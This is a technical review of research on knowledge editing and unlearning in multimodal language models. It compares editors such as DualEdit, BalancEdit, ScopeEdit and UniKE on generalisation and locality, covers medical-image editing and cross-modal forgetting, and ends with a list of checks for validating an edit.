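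Whether adding examples to an edit reduces overfitting depends on the kind of example. When Zhang and colleagues added rewordings to MEMIT's edits, the model gave the new answer for more wordings, but its results got worse on all the tests for overfitting. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, improved those results. Editing many unrelated facts together made little difference, perhaps because each fact still had only one example.

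Learn the Inference, a method that changes what the edit is trained to do, was more successful. It first gives the unedited model the new fact in the prompt, then trains the edit to reproduce the model's resulting internal representation of the subject and its output probabilities. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the probability of the edit's answer on the multi-step questions from 41.0 to 11.1 per cent. The correct answer's probability barely changed, at 17.2 per cent, and success on rewordings fell from 99.3 to 96.3 per cent. This is good evidence that much of the overfitting comes from the training objective and not just from the way the model stores facts.

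### What images add

Even without images, edits can overfit to wording, spread to similar facts and fail to transfer between forms of input. UNIKE's drop when the prompt changed also appeared in text answers, before any image was drawn. But some difficulties are greater or different when a model also processes pictures.

In a left-to-right model that receives the picture before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens are the same for every question. A change that acts on those tokens therefore reaches questions about the hydrant and the cone equally, just as a ROME edit reaches every fact about Microsoft. Unlike a name, which normally refers to one thing, a picture usually contains many things, and the others may have nothing to do with the edited one. The question has some influence by the last token, but in BLIP-2 unrelated questions about the same image were still 67.7 per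 cent similar to the edit.

Pictures also give the model another way to reach the same fact. Languages can do this too, as the experiment with Baichuan shows, but the issue arises in nearly every edit to a multimodal model. The DECODE paper found little overlap between the neurons for photographs and those for names, which is consistent with low similarity between the two inputs. Li and colleagues found that the effects of an edit on image and text tokens peaked together in the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5. An edit there may be more likely to transfer, but that alone doesn't keep it within its scope.

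Li and colleagues also note that image and text representations can differ in scale, which can make transfer easier in one direction than the other. For two keys with cosine similarity c, the smallest change passes on a share c|k′|/|k| of its correction, where |k| is the length of the edited key and |k′| that of the tested one. Suppose c is 0.4 and image keys are twice as long as text keys. An edit made in text then passes on 80 per cent of its correction to the image, but an edit made with the image passes on only 20 per cent to the text. Scale also matters when an editor combines both kinds of key in one estimate of C, because the larger vectors dominate the estimate.

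The remaining difference is in what the edit is meant to change. An edit made with a photograph can be meant to change what the model takes the picture to show or a fact about the thing shown, but Wu and colleagues point out that the usual training objective only requires the right words in the answer. The training example alone would not determine which change the editor makes, even if every input were perfectly separated from the others.

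## Which ways of editing generalise better, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tried to make edits generalise better by changing which layers they edit, what they train on and when an edit applies. Others leave the weights unchanged and supply the new fact with the question. Several of these methods score above 90 per cent on new images in MMEdit, but their clearest gains are in locality, and they do much worse when the test pictures resemble the edited one. Researchers have rarely checked whether an edit made with a photograph also changes the answer to a question that names what the photograph shows.

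### Editing image and text tokens at different layers

VisEdit finds the layers where image tokens matter most to the answer, which are in the middle-to-late part of the backbone, and changes the image tokens' hidden states there. It doesn't edit text tokens, so the answers to text-only questions never change.

Shi and colleagues argue that an editor should change both kinds of token, each at its own layer. They added noise to the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 samples and found that the layers most sensitive to noise were different for image tokens and text tokens. Their editor, DualEdit, therefore places one small trained module, an adapter, on the text tokens at layer 16 and another on the image tokens at layer 19. Each adapter computes

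ĥ = softmax(hW₁(hₑW₂)ᵀ) hₑW₃

where h holds the hidden states of the new input, hₑ holds those of the edited example, and the W matrices are learned. Each token of the new input is compared with the tokens of the edited example and receives a weighted mixture of their contents. A gate decides whether the adapters run at all. It takes the hidden state of the input's last token and switches the adapters on only if its cosine similarity to the edited example's last token is above a threshold.

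The table shows what each part contributes on BLIP-2, using MMEdit's questions and captions.

| Version of DualEdit | Questions, new images | Questions, image locality | Captions, new images | Captions, image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens only, with gate | 97.5% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 98.9% |
| Image tokens only, with gate | 95.5% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Both, without gate | 98.1% | 72.0% | 96.3% | 92.1% |
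| Both, with gate | 98.1% | 99.9% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

Editing both kinds of token helps a great deal with captions, but on questions it improves on editing text tokens alone by less than one point. The gate improves only locality and has no effect on generality. That benefit may depend on MMEdit's locality test, which is easy because it uses unrelated pictures. DualEdit's gate compares last tokens, and Gu and colleagues found that these are nearly as similar for unrelated questions about the same picture as for related ones. The gate would therefore probably make many more mistakes on those unrelated questions.

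The choice of layer also matters. Without the gate, editing both kinds of token at layer 30 lowered the score on new images to 52.3 per cent. Editing at layers 1 and 2 kept it at 92.8 per cent, but image locality was only 31.3 per cent. Although early-layer editing reduced Entity Identity Confusion in LLaVA, edits at very early layers seem hard to keep specific.

### Training on variants of the edit

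Han and colleagues' De-VQA loss trains an editor to preserve answers when the picture changes. Two methods from 2026, both additions to existing editors, have the complementary goal of making the model treat different versions of the edited input alike.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, treat rewordings and new images as data from a distribution the editor has not seen. Their method, ODEdit, combines three losses. One makes the new answer more probable on the edited input, and another penalises changes to the output on unrelated inputs. The third compares the model's final hidden states for edited inputs, e, with those for their rephrased versions, r:

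L_gen = E[k(e, e′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(e, r)]

Here E is an average over pairs, and k is large for vectors close together and near zero for those far apart. The loss is zero when the two groups have the same distribution, and it grows as they separate. ODEdit adds a penalty that rises when the total loss is sensitive to the conditions that vary between inputs. A small network sets the strength of this penalty and learns to maximise the penalty, while the editor learns to reduce the total.

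Su and colleagues added ODEdit to four editors, WISE, MEND, T-Patcher and UniKE, and tested each on two models and both of MMEdit's tasks. Generality rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The largest gain was 3.3 percentage points, for T-Patcher on MiniGPT-4. Gains were somewhat larger after several edits in a row. After ten edits on BLIP-2, for example, UniKE's generality on questions was 81.3 per cent with ODEdit and 76.6 per cent without it.

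The gains seem to come from aligning the hidden states. Without the loss that aligns them, the UniKE editor with ODEdit scored 86.6 per cent for generality on BLIP-2's questions, slightly below the 87.2 per cent it scored without ODEdit, so the other losses and the sensitivity penalty did not improve generality by themselves. Using several rephrasings of each edit was no better than using one.

ODEdit uses a lot of memory and training time for gains of this size. With MEND on BLIP-2, it increased memory use from 14.8 to 36.1 gigabytes and training steps from 25,000 to 45,000. Each step also took longer, so total training time roughly doubled.

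*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) introduces adversarial subspace alignment, which creates its own variants:

1. It takes the vectors for the edited image and question and computes the direction in which a small change would most reduce the probability of the new answer.
2. It moves the vectors a short distance in that direction from random starting points, which gives four variants.
3. It runs the original and the variants through the model and collects their hidden states at the edited layer, scaled to length 1.
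4. It trains the edited layer to make these hidden states point the same way.

For the last step, the method stacks the hidden states into a matrix and computes its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss is

L_align = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) ]

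where the constant τ controls how strongly the loss favours a single direction. The original's hidden state stays fixed in this step, so the variants move towards it.

On BLIP-2's questions, this raised WISE's generality from 84.8 to 94.0 per cent, the largest gain from either method on single edits. On captions, WISE gained 3.7 points, and in every other single-edit comparison the gain was 2.3 points or less. WISE's image locality on BLIP-2 was about 10 per cent with or without the alignment, so its edits changed most answers about unrelated pictures. After 100 edits in a row, alignment raised generality on questions from 34.9 to 50.9 per cent but lowered image locality from 7.3 to 3.4 per cent.

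The adversarial variants seem to matter little. When the researchers used the original samples instead, generality on BLIP-2's questions was still 92.0 per cent, so the variants account for only two of the nine points gained. Raising the maximum perturbation size from 0.00001 to 0.1 changed generality on captions by less than half a point. The form of the alignment loss mattered more. Replacing it with a simple cosine loss lowered generality on questions to 87.0 per cent.

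Adversarial subspace alignment has much lower overhead than ODEdit. Adding it to WISE increased running time by 5 per cent on BLIP-2 and 33 per cent on MiniGPT-4, and memory use by less than 1 per cent on both.

### Giving each edit its own radius

BalancEdit leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a store of edits, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry contains a key, a radius and a fine-tuned copy of the layer. The key is the average of the hidden states that reach the layer for the edited input. For a new input, the model finds the nearest key. If the input is within that key's radius, the fine-tuned copy processes it. Otherwise, the original layer does.

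Guo and colleagues set the radius separately for each edit, using two examples that need no extra data. For the edit that changes a computer's brand from HP to Lenovo, the positive example is the same photograph with a reworded question, and the negative example is the same question with a black image. The radius is

ε = α · d(positive, key) + (1 − α) · d(negative, key)

where d is the distance between hidden states. The formula as printed has the two weights the other way round, but this version matches the results. If the positive example is 2 units from the key and the negative one 10, an α of 0.2 gives a radius of 8.4.

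On MiniGPT-4, Guo and colleagues used an α of 0.2. The extremes show the trade-off on OKEDIT, their benchmark with similar-looking pictures.

| α | Rewordings | New images | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative example only) | 100.0% | 95.2% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 76.5% | 53.1% |
| 1 (positive example only) | 45.9% | 24.2% | 100.0% |

BalancEdit balances generalisation and locality better than MEND on this benchmark. On BLIP-2, it scored 65.4 per cent on new images and 61.2 per cent for locality, compared with MEND's 88.3 and 28.9 per cent. BalancEdit scored much lower on new images than on rewordings, probably because the positive example it uses to set the radius changes only the wording. The calculation therefore doesn't measure how far away another photograph of the same thing might be.

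BalancEdit needs no training beforehand and takes about 8 seconds per edit on BLIP-2. MEND takes 1.5 seconds but first needs 22 hours of training. However, BalancEdit must store extra layer weights and search its keys for every input, which slows the model's answers. Keys can also collide as they accumulate. After 50 edits in a row on MiniGPT-4, locality was 46.3 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent when each edit was made separately.

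A radius around the edited input also doesn't cover questions that need a further step of reasoning. Guo and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Elon Musk the head of X. The question "Which social app is headed by the leader of SpaceX?" depends on this fact but may be too far from the key to activate the edit.

### Controlling a stream of edits

LiveEdit gives each edit its own small module, called a low-rank expert, and selects among the experts for each new input. This limits interference between edits, but memory use grows with every edit.

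Li and colleagues instead write all edits into the model's weights and try to control how far each one spreads. Their editor, ScopeEdit, changes the last seven layers of the backbone and the projector. In the backbone, it divides every update into two parts that act on perpendicular sets of directions, so neither can overwrite the other. It always writes the local part, which is meant to make the edit itself reliable. The shared part is meant to carry the edit to other versions of the input, and ScopeEdit multiplies it by a gate:

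γ = S(β(cos − τ)) · min(|zₜ|, |zᵥ|) / max(|zₜ|, |zᵥ|)

Here zₜ and zᵥ are the projected keys for the question and the picture, and cos is their cosine similarity. The function S converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply S rises, and τ is a threshold. The gate is close to 1 only if the two keys point in similar directions and have similar lengths.

ScopeEdit protects earlier edits by multiplying each update by (I + C)⁻¹, where C adds up the keys of past edits. If those keys have a total squared length of 9 in some direction, the next update in that direction shrinks to a tenth of its size. ScopeEdit can revise this matrix after each edit without storing the edits.

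The table gives results on MMEdit's questions after 100 edits in a row. M-ORE is a similar editor that protects earlier edits but doesn't divide its updates into local and shared parts.

| Editor | BLIP-2, edited input | BLIP-2, new images | BLIP-2, image locality | LLaVA, edited input | LLaVA, new images | LLaVA, image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 1.0% | 1.0% | 77.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 61.7% |
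| SERAC | 88.0% | 88.0% | 37.6% | 87.7% | 67.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveEdit | 91.8% | 85.0% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 81.5% | 95.3% |
| M-ORE | 99.1% | 83.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 90.0% |
| ScopeEdit | 98.8% | 88.8% | 96.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 91.4% |

ScopeEdit scores three to five points higher than M-ORE on new images. The difference is larger on captions, where a single-part version of ScopeEdit scored 78.4 per cent on LLaVA and the full version scored 86.5 per cent. Removing the gate raised the score on new images to 89.8 per cent, but lowered image locality from 91.6 to 89.8 per cent and text locality from 98.2 to 95.0 per cent. The division into two parts therefore helps the edit generalise, while the gate slightly improves locality but reduces generalisation to new images.

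Locality is much worse on VLKEB's similar-looking pictures. After 100 edits, ScopeEdit's image locality was 51.2 per cent on LLaVA and 10.5 per cent on BLIP-2. Its portability on LLaVA was 60.7 per cent, compared with SERAC's 41.1 per cent and the 40.4 per cent that Huang and colleagues reported for the unedited model. But M-ORE also scored 60.6 per cent on portability, so the improvement doesn't come from ScopeEdit's control of scope.

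ScopeEdit takes about 0.93 seconds per edit on LLaVA, slightly more than M-ORE, and neither time nor memory increases with the number of edits.

### Keeping the new fact outside the weights

In-context editing generalises well because the new fact is in the prompt each time the model answers. In Pan and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, the in-context method IKE scored about 94 per cent on both rewordings and new images, but its image locality was 2.5 per cent because the added examples also affected answers to unrelated questions.

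Their UniKE editor combines in-context knowledge with a change to the model's feed-forward layers. It relies on the fact that the effect of examples in a prompt can be separated from the rest of the attention output:

a = α · a_input + (1 − α) · a_examples

where a_input is the output if a token could attend only to the original input, a_examples is the output if it could attend only to the examples, and α is the share of attention that goes to the original input. If a token gives 30 per cent of its attention to the examples, they contribute 30 per cent of the output. An editor can therefore store the examples as hidden states and add their contribution directly, without lengthening the prompt.

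The UniKE editor does this in the last four layers, using the 40 stored examples most similar to the input. It also adds new key-value pairs to the feed-forward layers, as T-Patcher does. Each part helps to regulate the other. Pan and colleagues want less relevant examples to have less influence, so they set α by comparing the examples with the input. However, their printed formula gives less similar examples more weight. They also compare hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, and shift the new values in the direction from incorrect to correct.

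The next table shows how these parts work together on MiniGPT-4.

| Version | Rewordings | New images | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New key-value pairs only | 69.2% | 67.4% | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Stored examples only | 92.2% | 93.3% | 54.1% | 30.5% |
| Key-value pairs and ordinary IKE | 79.0% | 71.8% | 63.8% | 50.1% |
| Key-value pairs and stored examples | 93.2% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 85.3% |
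| Full UniKE editor | 97.4% | 92.8% | 98.7% | 88.8% |

Simply adding IKE to the new key-value pairs gave poor results on every measure. Most of the improvement came from moving the examples into the hidden states, and the mutual regulation added three to four points on each measure. The editor still loses accuracy over a series of edits. After 20 edits to questions, it scored 81.2 per cent on new images and 79.6 per cent on image locality.

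*ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. A dermatologist who corrects a diagnosis, for instance, can list the visible features and medical facts that support the right one. The editor is designed for users who correct a model one mistake at a time, whereas LiveEdit needs training on a complete set of edits, with examples inside and outside the scope of each.

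ReasonEdit matches each of these statements with the part of the picture that shows it. Users can crop the picture, or the model can search for the parts that best fit the statement. ReasonEdit then stores each statement under a key made from both the text and the picture. For each new question, it finds the nearest keys and adds their statements to the prompt, unless even the nearest key is too far away. A statement about one visible feature can apply to many pictures, so an edit can help with cases that have a different answer but depend on the same reasoning. Qiu and colleagues report that ReasonEdit generalised better than existing editors on four models. Its main drawbacks are that it takes up the user's time, needs an extra search for each question and makes the prompt longer.

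### Why retrieval depends on the geometry of the embeddings

DualEdit, BalancEdit and ReasonEdit all assume that inputs within an edit's scope are closer to the edit than inputs outside it. Whether this is true depends on the relative weight of the picture and the question in the embedding, the vector that represents an input.

ReasonEdit's embedding joins a vector from one layer of the vision encoder to a sentence vector for the question, multiplied by a weight w. If the picture parts of two inputs are dᵥ apart and their text parts dₜ apart, the distance between the whole vectors is

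d = √(dᵥ² + w²dₜ²)

Suppose an edit changes which author a model names when shown a photograph of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*. The table gives invented distances between the edit and four new inputs.

| New input | Should the edit apply? | dᵥ | dₜ | d if w = 1 | d if w = 2 | d if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of the book, same question | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
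| Same photograph, reworded question | Yes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Same photograph, colour of the cover | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Photograph of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, same question | No | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

No radius works if the embedding puts an input the edit should cover further away than one it shouldn't. This happens with a weight of 1, where the second photograph is further from the edit than the question about the cover, and with a weight of 4, where the rewording is further away than the photograph of the wrong book. With a weight of 2, a radius of 0.9 separates the inputs correctly.

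Qiu and colleagues call an embedding vision-biased if it puts different questions about the same picture too close together, and language-biased if it puts different pictures with the same question too close together. They found vision bias in embeddings from a single vision layer and language bias in those from a single language layer. To choose a better embedding, they treat each picture-question pair as a point in a network, with stronger links between pairs whose embeddings are closer. They measure modularity, which is high when the links within expected groups are stronger than chance would predict. They select the vision layer that best groups each pair with slightly altered versions of itself, and the weight w that best balances grouping by picture with grouping by question.

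BalancEdit's results also depend heavily on which layer's embeddings it uses and how it compares them. On BLIP-2, moving its codebook from layer 31 to layer 30 raised the score on new images from 65.4 to 78.4 per cent but lowered locality from 61.2 to 45.0 per cent. The same move on MiniGPT-4 had the opposite effect, so the best layer for one model may not suit another. Replacing ordinary distance with cosine similarity on MiniGPT-4 raised the score on new images by eight points and lowered locality by eleven.

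### How the methods compare on MMEdit

Several of these editors have been scored on MMEdit's questions after single edits to BLIP-2. The same studies also tested MEND, which provides a common reference point.

| Editor | Rewordings | New images | Image locality | MEND in same study, new images | MEND in same study, image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualEdit | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 91.9% | 65.2% |
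| VisEdit | 96.6% | 97.0% | 84.9% | 91.9% | 65.2% |
| UniKE editor | 98.4% | 94.8% | 96.7% | 79.1% | 96.6% |
| BalancEdit | 99.2% | 90.3% | 80.0% | 96.8% | 69.4% |

DualEdit has the best scores for new images and locality, but MEND's scores vary too much between studies to support an exact ranking. MEND's score on new images ranges from 79.1 to 96.8 per cent, and its image locality from 65.2 to 96.6 per cent. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between the new editors. DualEdit's lead over VisEdit is more reliable because Shi and colleagues tested both, but it is large only for locality.

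UniKE's results also vary between papers. On MiniGPT-4, Pan and colleagues report 97.4 per cent on rewordings and 92.8 per cent on new images, while Su and colleagues report a single generality score of 81.3 per cent. The difference is several times the two points that ODEdit added in the same test.

### Transfer between photographs and names

The generality tests for DualEdit, ODEdit, adversarial subspace alignment, BalancEdit, ScopeEdit and the UniKE editor all include a picture, as do the comparisons above that involve VisEdit and LiveEdit. ReasonEdit's datasets consist of questions about images. Li and colleagues call some of their results cross-modal generalisation, but the tests use rewordings and other images. None of these results shows whether an edit made with a photograph of a book also works when a question gives only its title, or the reverse.

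IKE and DECODE's two-stream editing do have scores for this kind of transfer. Both did well on it but also changed many unrelated answers.

The designs of some other editors make transfer to text-only questions unlikely. An edit made with VisEdit can't affect a text-only question, because there are no image tokens to change. BalancEdit uses a black image as its example of an input outside the edit's scope, so it may also exclude questions that name the book but have no picture. MC-MKE pairs its text questions with a black image, so BalancEdit could do badly on them. DualEdit can change text tokens, but its gate would first have to classify the text-only question as similar to the edited example.

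ODEdit could be adapted more easily, because its alignment loss can compare any two versions of an input, and one of them could be a question that names the book. That comparison would suit an edit that changes the book's author, but not one that changes only which book the model identifies in the photograph.

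## How far can an edited multimodal system be relied on?

Edited multimodal models are not yet dependable enough for uses where a wrong answer could do serious harm. In tests on medical images, editing methods often failed to carry a correction over to related cases and also made correct answers wrong. Removing knowledge is similarly unreliable, because a model that no longer gives a fact in answer to text questions may still give it when shown a picture.

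### Correcting a medical model

A hospital might want to correct a model that misses a finding on an X-ray. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) introduces M3Bench, a benchmark for testing such corrections. It has 16,276 questions about 1,398 medical images. The models answer in their own words, and the edits target mistakes they actually made.

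The researchers tested MEND, GRACE, BalancEdit and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The table gives results for single edits to HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, the largest of the six models. Rows marked "corrects" give the share of previously wrong answers that became right, so an unedited model would score zero. Rows marked "keeps" give the share of previously right answers that stayed right. Each row has its own set of edits, so comparisons between rows are approximate.

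| Test | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | 27% | 61% | 96% | 95% |
| Corrects: same question, matching image | 35% | 63% | 76% | 88% |
| Corrects: reworded question | 51% | 19% | 57% | 67% |
| Corrects: same condition, other type of scan | 12% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| Corrects: image with several findings | 13% | 24% | 13% | 36% |
| Keeps: same question, unrelated image | 39% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
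| Keeps: different question, same condition | 77% | 72% | 93% | 71% |
| Keeps: same condition, other type of scan | 93% | 95% | 97% | 79% |
| Keeps: other finding in the same image | 7% | 9% | 55% | 49% |
| Adds no error on the patient's later scan | 57% | 62% | 57% | 52% |

MEND usually failed on the edited question itself, and GRACE rarely produced the corrected answer when the question was reworded. BalancEdit and LoRA did much better on both, but no editor's corrections carried over to another type of scan in more than 15 per cent of cases. LoRA had the best result on this test for any of the four medical models, at 41 per cent.

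Suppose a radiologist uses LoRA to correct this model after it misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray. At these average rates, the edited model would also correct 88 per cent of the same mistakes on matching images, but only 15 per cent on other types of scan and 36 per cent on images with several findings. About half of its correct answers about other findings in the same image would become wrong.

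The correction could also cause the model to misread the patient's later scans. In one case, a BalancEdit edit taught the model to recognise consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Three months later, the patient's scan was healthy. The unedited model classified it correctly, but the edited model reported consolidation again.

An edited model can score highly on matching images by using a shortcut. On LLaVA-Med, a smaller medical model, LoRA corrected 98 per cent of wrong answers on matching images but kept only 40 per cent of right answers when the same question came with an unrelated image. Many of M3Bench's questions are yes-or-no questions. If an edit made the model answer "yes" regardless of the image, the model would detect every case of a disease it had previously missed, but it would also diagnose the disease in every healthy patient.

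### Two hundred corrections

A hospital would probably need to make many corrections. On HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, LoRA kept 81 per cent of right answers to different questions about the same condition after one edit, 46 per cent after 100 and 7 per cent after 200. BalancEdit kept 55 per cent after 200 edits, but its success on the edited questions fell from 100 to 67 per cent. LDKE, which was tested on general images, failed after only ten edits.

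The best editor depends partly on how many edits a model will receive. Zhu and colleagues call BalancEdit the most well-rounded editor, which fits its results after 200 edits, but after single edits LoRA had a higher overall score than BalancEdit on all four medical models.

BalancEdit's results also depend on the radius within which each stored edit applies. With the narrowest radius tested on the 7B model, BalancEdit stored 200 edits in 131 separate copies of a layer and succeeded on 93 per cent of the edited questions. With the wider radius that Zhu and colleagues chose for their main results, the edits shared 11 copies and BalancEdit succeeded on 69 per cent. They chose each model's radius using results on the benchmark, so the editor might do worse in a hospital that has no comparable test set.

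### Why medical edits interfere with each other

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to how similar medical inputs are inside the models. They scaled each input's embedding xᵢ to length 1 and calculated

R = ‖(1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ‖

R is 1 if all N embeddings point the same way and close to 0 if they point evenly in all directions. On the medical dataset SLAKE, R was 0.83 for LLaVA and 0.89 for LLaVA-Med, so medical training had made the embeddings point in more similar directions.

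R² is the average cosine similarity across all pairs, so that average rose from about 0.68 to 0.79. Under the one-layer formula for the smallest change, a typical edit to LLaVA-Med would apply about 79 per cent of its correction to the average medical question. This figure is only an illustration, because these embeddings are not the exact inputs to an edited layer. It is consistent, though, with BalancEdit scoring higher overall on two general models than on the medical ones after 200 edits.

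Other medical benchmarks also report poor generalisation. In *MultiMedBench*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that editing methods struggle with generalisation and with reasoning about rare cases. For text-only medical models, *Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports that editing only the answer often makes superficial changes, and that editing in a rationale written by the model works better.

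### Does removal in one form hold in the other?

Unlearning means training a model to stop giving out certain knowledge while keeping the rest, for example when someone asks a developer to erase their personal data. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) reported that removal was often incomplete across text and images. *UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built matching text and image questions about 500 invented and 153 real people, and found the same mismatch between text and images in existing methods.

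*CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to compare unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, Gradient Difference, trains the model away from the facts it should forget and towards those it should keep. The researchers' own method, also called CAUSE, trains on both forms and limits how far it suppresses each fact. The table shows accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions when the model had to forget 5 per cent of the invented people.

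| Method | Forget, image | Forget, text | Keep, image | Keep, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.0% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 70.8% |
| Gradient Difference, images | 36.0% | 70.0% | 46.3% | 67.3% |
| Gradient Difference, both forms | 32.0% | 28.0% | 40.1% | 33.0% |
| CAUSE, both forms | 14.0% | 20.0% | 82.3% | 63.5% |

Training on images barely affected the text answers. It also wasn't very selective on images, where accuracy fell by 52 points for the people the model was meant to forget and by 43 for those it was meant to keep. Training on both forms spread much of this damage to text. CAUSE was far more selective, but when the researchers checked individual facts, the model still gave 20 per cent of the removed facts in at least one form, and 14 per cent in only one.

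*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what the models had learned in their original training about 250 real people, places and works. The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B with NPO, a method that makes true statements about the target less probable than in the original model. The last column covers knowledge of related people and things, which the model should retain.

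| Unlearning | Test | Facts to forget, before and after | Related facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.3% → 67.4% |
| Text | Image | 82.6% → 71.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% |
| Image | Image | 82.6% → 45.2% | 80.8% → 66.1% |
| Image | Text | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.3% → 69.8% |

After unlearning in text, accuracy on image questions fell by 11.6 points for the facts to forget and 11.9 for related facts, so the small apparent transfer may be general damage. Unlearning with images carried over better to text, where accuracy fell by 22.2 points for the facts to forget and 12.5 for related ones. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, showed the same asymmetry.

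Unlearning with images alone thus carried over to text somewhat in Qwen3-VL but hardly at all in LLaVA-1.5. The models may recall facts differently, as Venhoff and colleagues found for LLaVA and an earlier Qwen model. The facts also differ, because LLaVA had been trained on the invented people only shortly before the unlearning.

Accuracy on direct questions can also overstate how much information about a person has been removed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught models about 60 invented people and then removed the information about five of them. With one method, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on direct questions about the removed people fell from 98.6 to 44.8 per cent, but its accuracy on questions that combined several clues about a person rose from 71.1 to 75.6 per cent.

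On Qwen3-VL-8B, the same method reduced accuracy on the combined questions to 33.3 per cent, close to the 28.9 per cent scored by a model that had never learned about these people. But accuracy on direct questions about the people the model was meant to remember fell from 100 to 64 per cent. In 16 of 20 comparisons, removing five people left more knowledge behind than removing one. *MLUBench* reports severe, cumulative degradation when removal requests arrive one after another.

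### Limits of the evidence

Much of the research on multimodal editing uses open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, including several from 2023, such as BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Tests on 32- and 34-billion-parameter models suggest that size alone doesn't make edits dependable. Newer models have problems too. After a single LoRA edit, Qwen3.5-2B kept only 25 per cent of its right answers when M3Bench paired the same question with unrelated images. But none of these studies edited a leading commercial model, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

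Most benchmarks also use invented facts, which conflict with what the model learned in training. A true update might fit better with the rest of what it learned. Many tests make only one edit and then restore the model, whereas a developer would usually keep each correction and add more.

M3Bench avoids some of these problems, but its images come from public datasets instead of one hospital's patients. In its test of images with several findings, 660 of the 1,000 edits concern brain oedema, so the scores may be a poor guide to edits about other conditions.

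### Alternatives to editing

Retraining without the unwanted data is the most thorough way to remove knowledge, but Liu and colleagues note that it is often too expensive. Fine-tuning costs less, but in MMKU-Bench, Fu and colleagues found that it and training on human feedback tended to make models forget other things. Editing preserved general ability better but struggled with continual updates. The damage varies by method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, unlearning with LoRA changed Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the general benchmark MME by less than 0.6 per cent, but one method lowered its score on science questions from 74.3 to 68.5 per cent.

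Developers can also keep facts in an external store and retrieve them for each question. They can then correct an entry directly, but the system must still find that entry from either a photograph or a name and must not apply it to other things. A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, works much like in-context editing. IKE's low stability suggests that a fact supplied this way can also affect answers about other things.

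External storage doesn't guarantee complete removal either. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested assistants that store text and images about their users, including the commercial memory system Mem0. Systems that deleted a text entry revealed the fact it contained in fewer than 1 per cent of direct tests, compared with 17 per cent when a system kept the entry and was only told to forget it.

Images made deletion harder. After the researchers deleted the text and images stored for each fact, a model could still infer 12 per cent of the facts from images stored for other reasons. Checking the content of the remaining images reduced this to 2 per cent, but also removed 21 per cent of the images that the user wanted to keep.

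### Checks before relying on an edit

The failures in these experiments suggest seven checks, which the table applies to two edits of the book example. The first changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* to William Gibson, and the second makes the model identify the photographed book as *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

| Check | Test question | Author changed to Gibson | Book relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
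| New image | Another photograph of the novel: "Who is the author of the book in the image?" | William Gibson | Harper Lee |
| New wording | Original photograph: "Who wrote the novel shown here?" | William Gibson | Harper Lee |
| Name only | No image: "Who wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman*?" | William Gibson | John Fowles |
| Image only | The cover with its title hidden: "Who is the author of the book in the image?" | William Gibson | Harper Lee |
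| Another thing | Photograph of *Pride and Prejudice*: "Who is the author of the book in the image?" | Jane Austen | Jane Austen |
| Old identity | Original photograph: "Is this novel set in Alabama or England?" | England | Alabama |
| Further step | Original photograph: "Name another novel by this book's author." | *Neuromancer*, for example | *Go Set a Watchman* |

Hiding the title matters because otherwise the model can read the book's name as well as see its picture. When checking for the old identity, testers should also swap the order of the two options, in case the model favours whichever comes first. They should ask the unedited model the same questions and check that it knows the facts needed for the further step. For a medical model, the new images should include other types of scan, patients with several findings and later scans of the same patient.

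The model should write its answers freely, and testers should repeat the checks after later edits. They should also count how many edits pass all seven checks, because separate averages don't show how many edits fail at least one. If 90 per cent of edits pass each check, between 30 and 90 per cent could pass all seven. The figure would be about 48 per cent if the failures were independent.

A few successful answers also can't rule out rare errors. If 100 independent tests of unrelated questions find no broken answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 tests without a failure.
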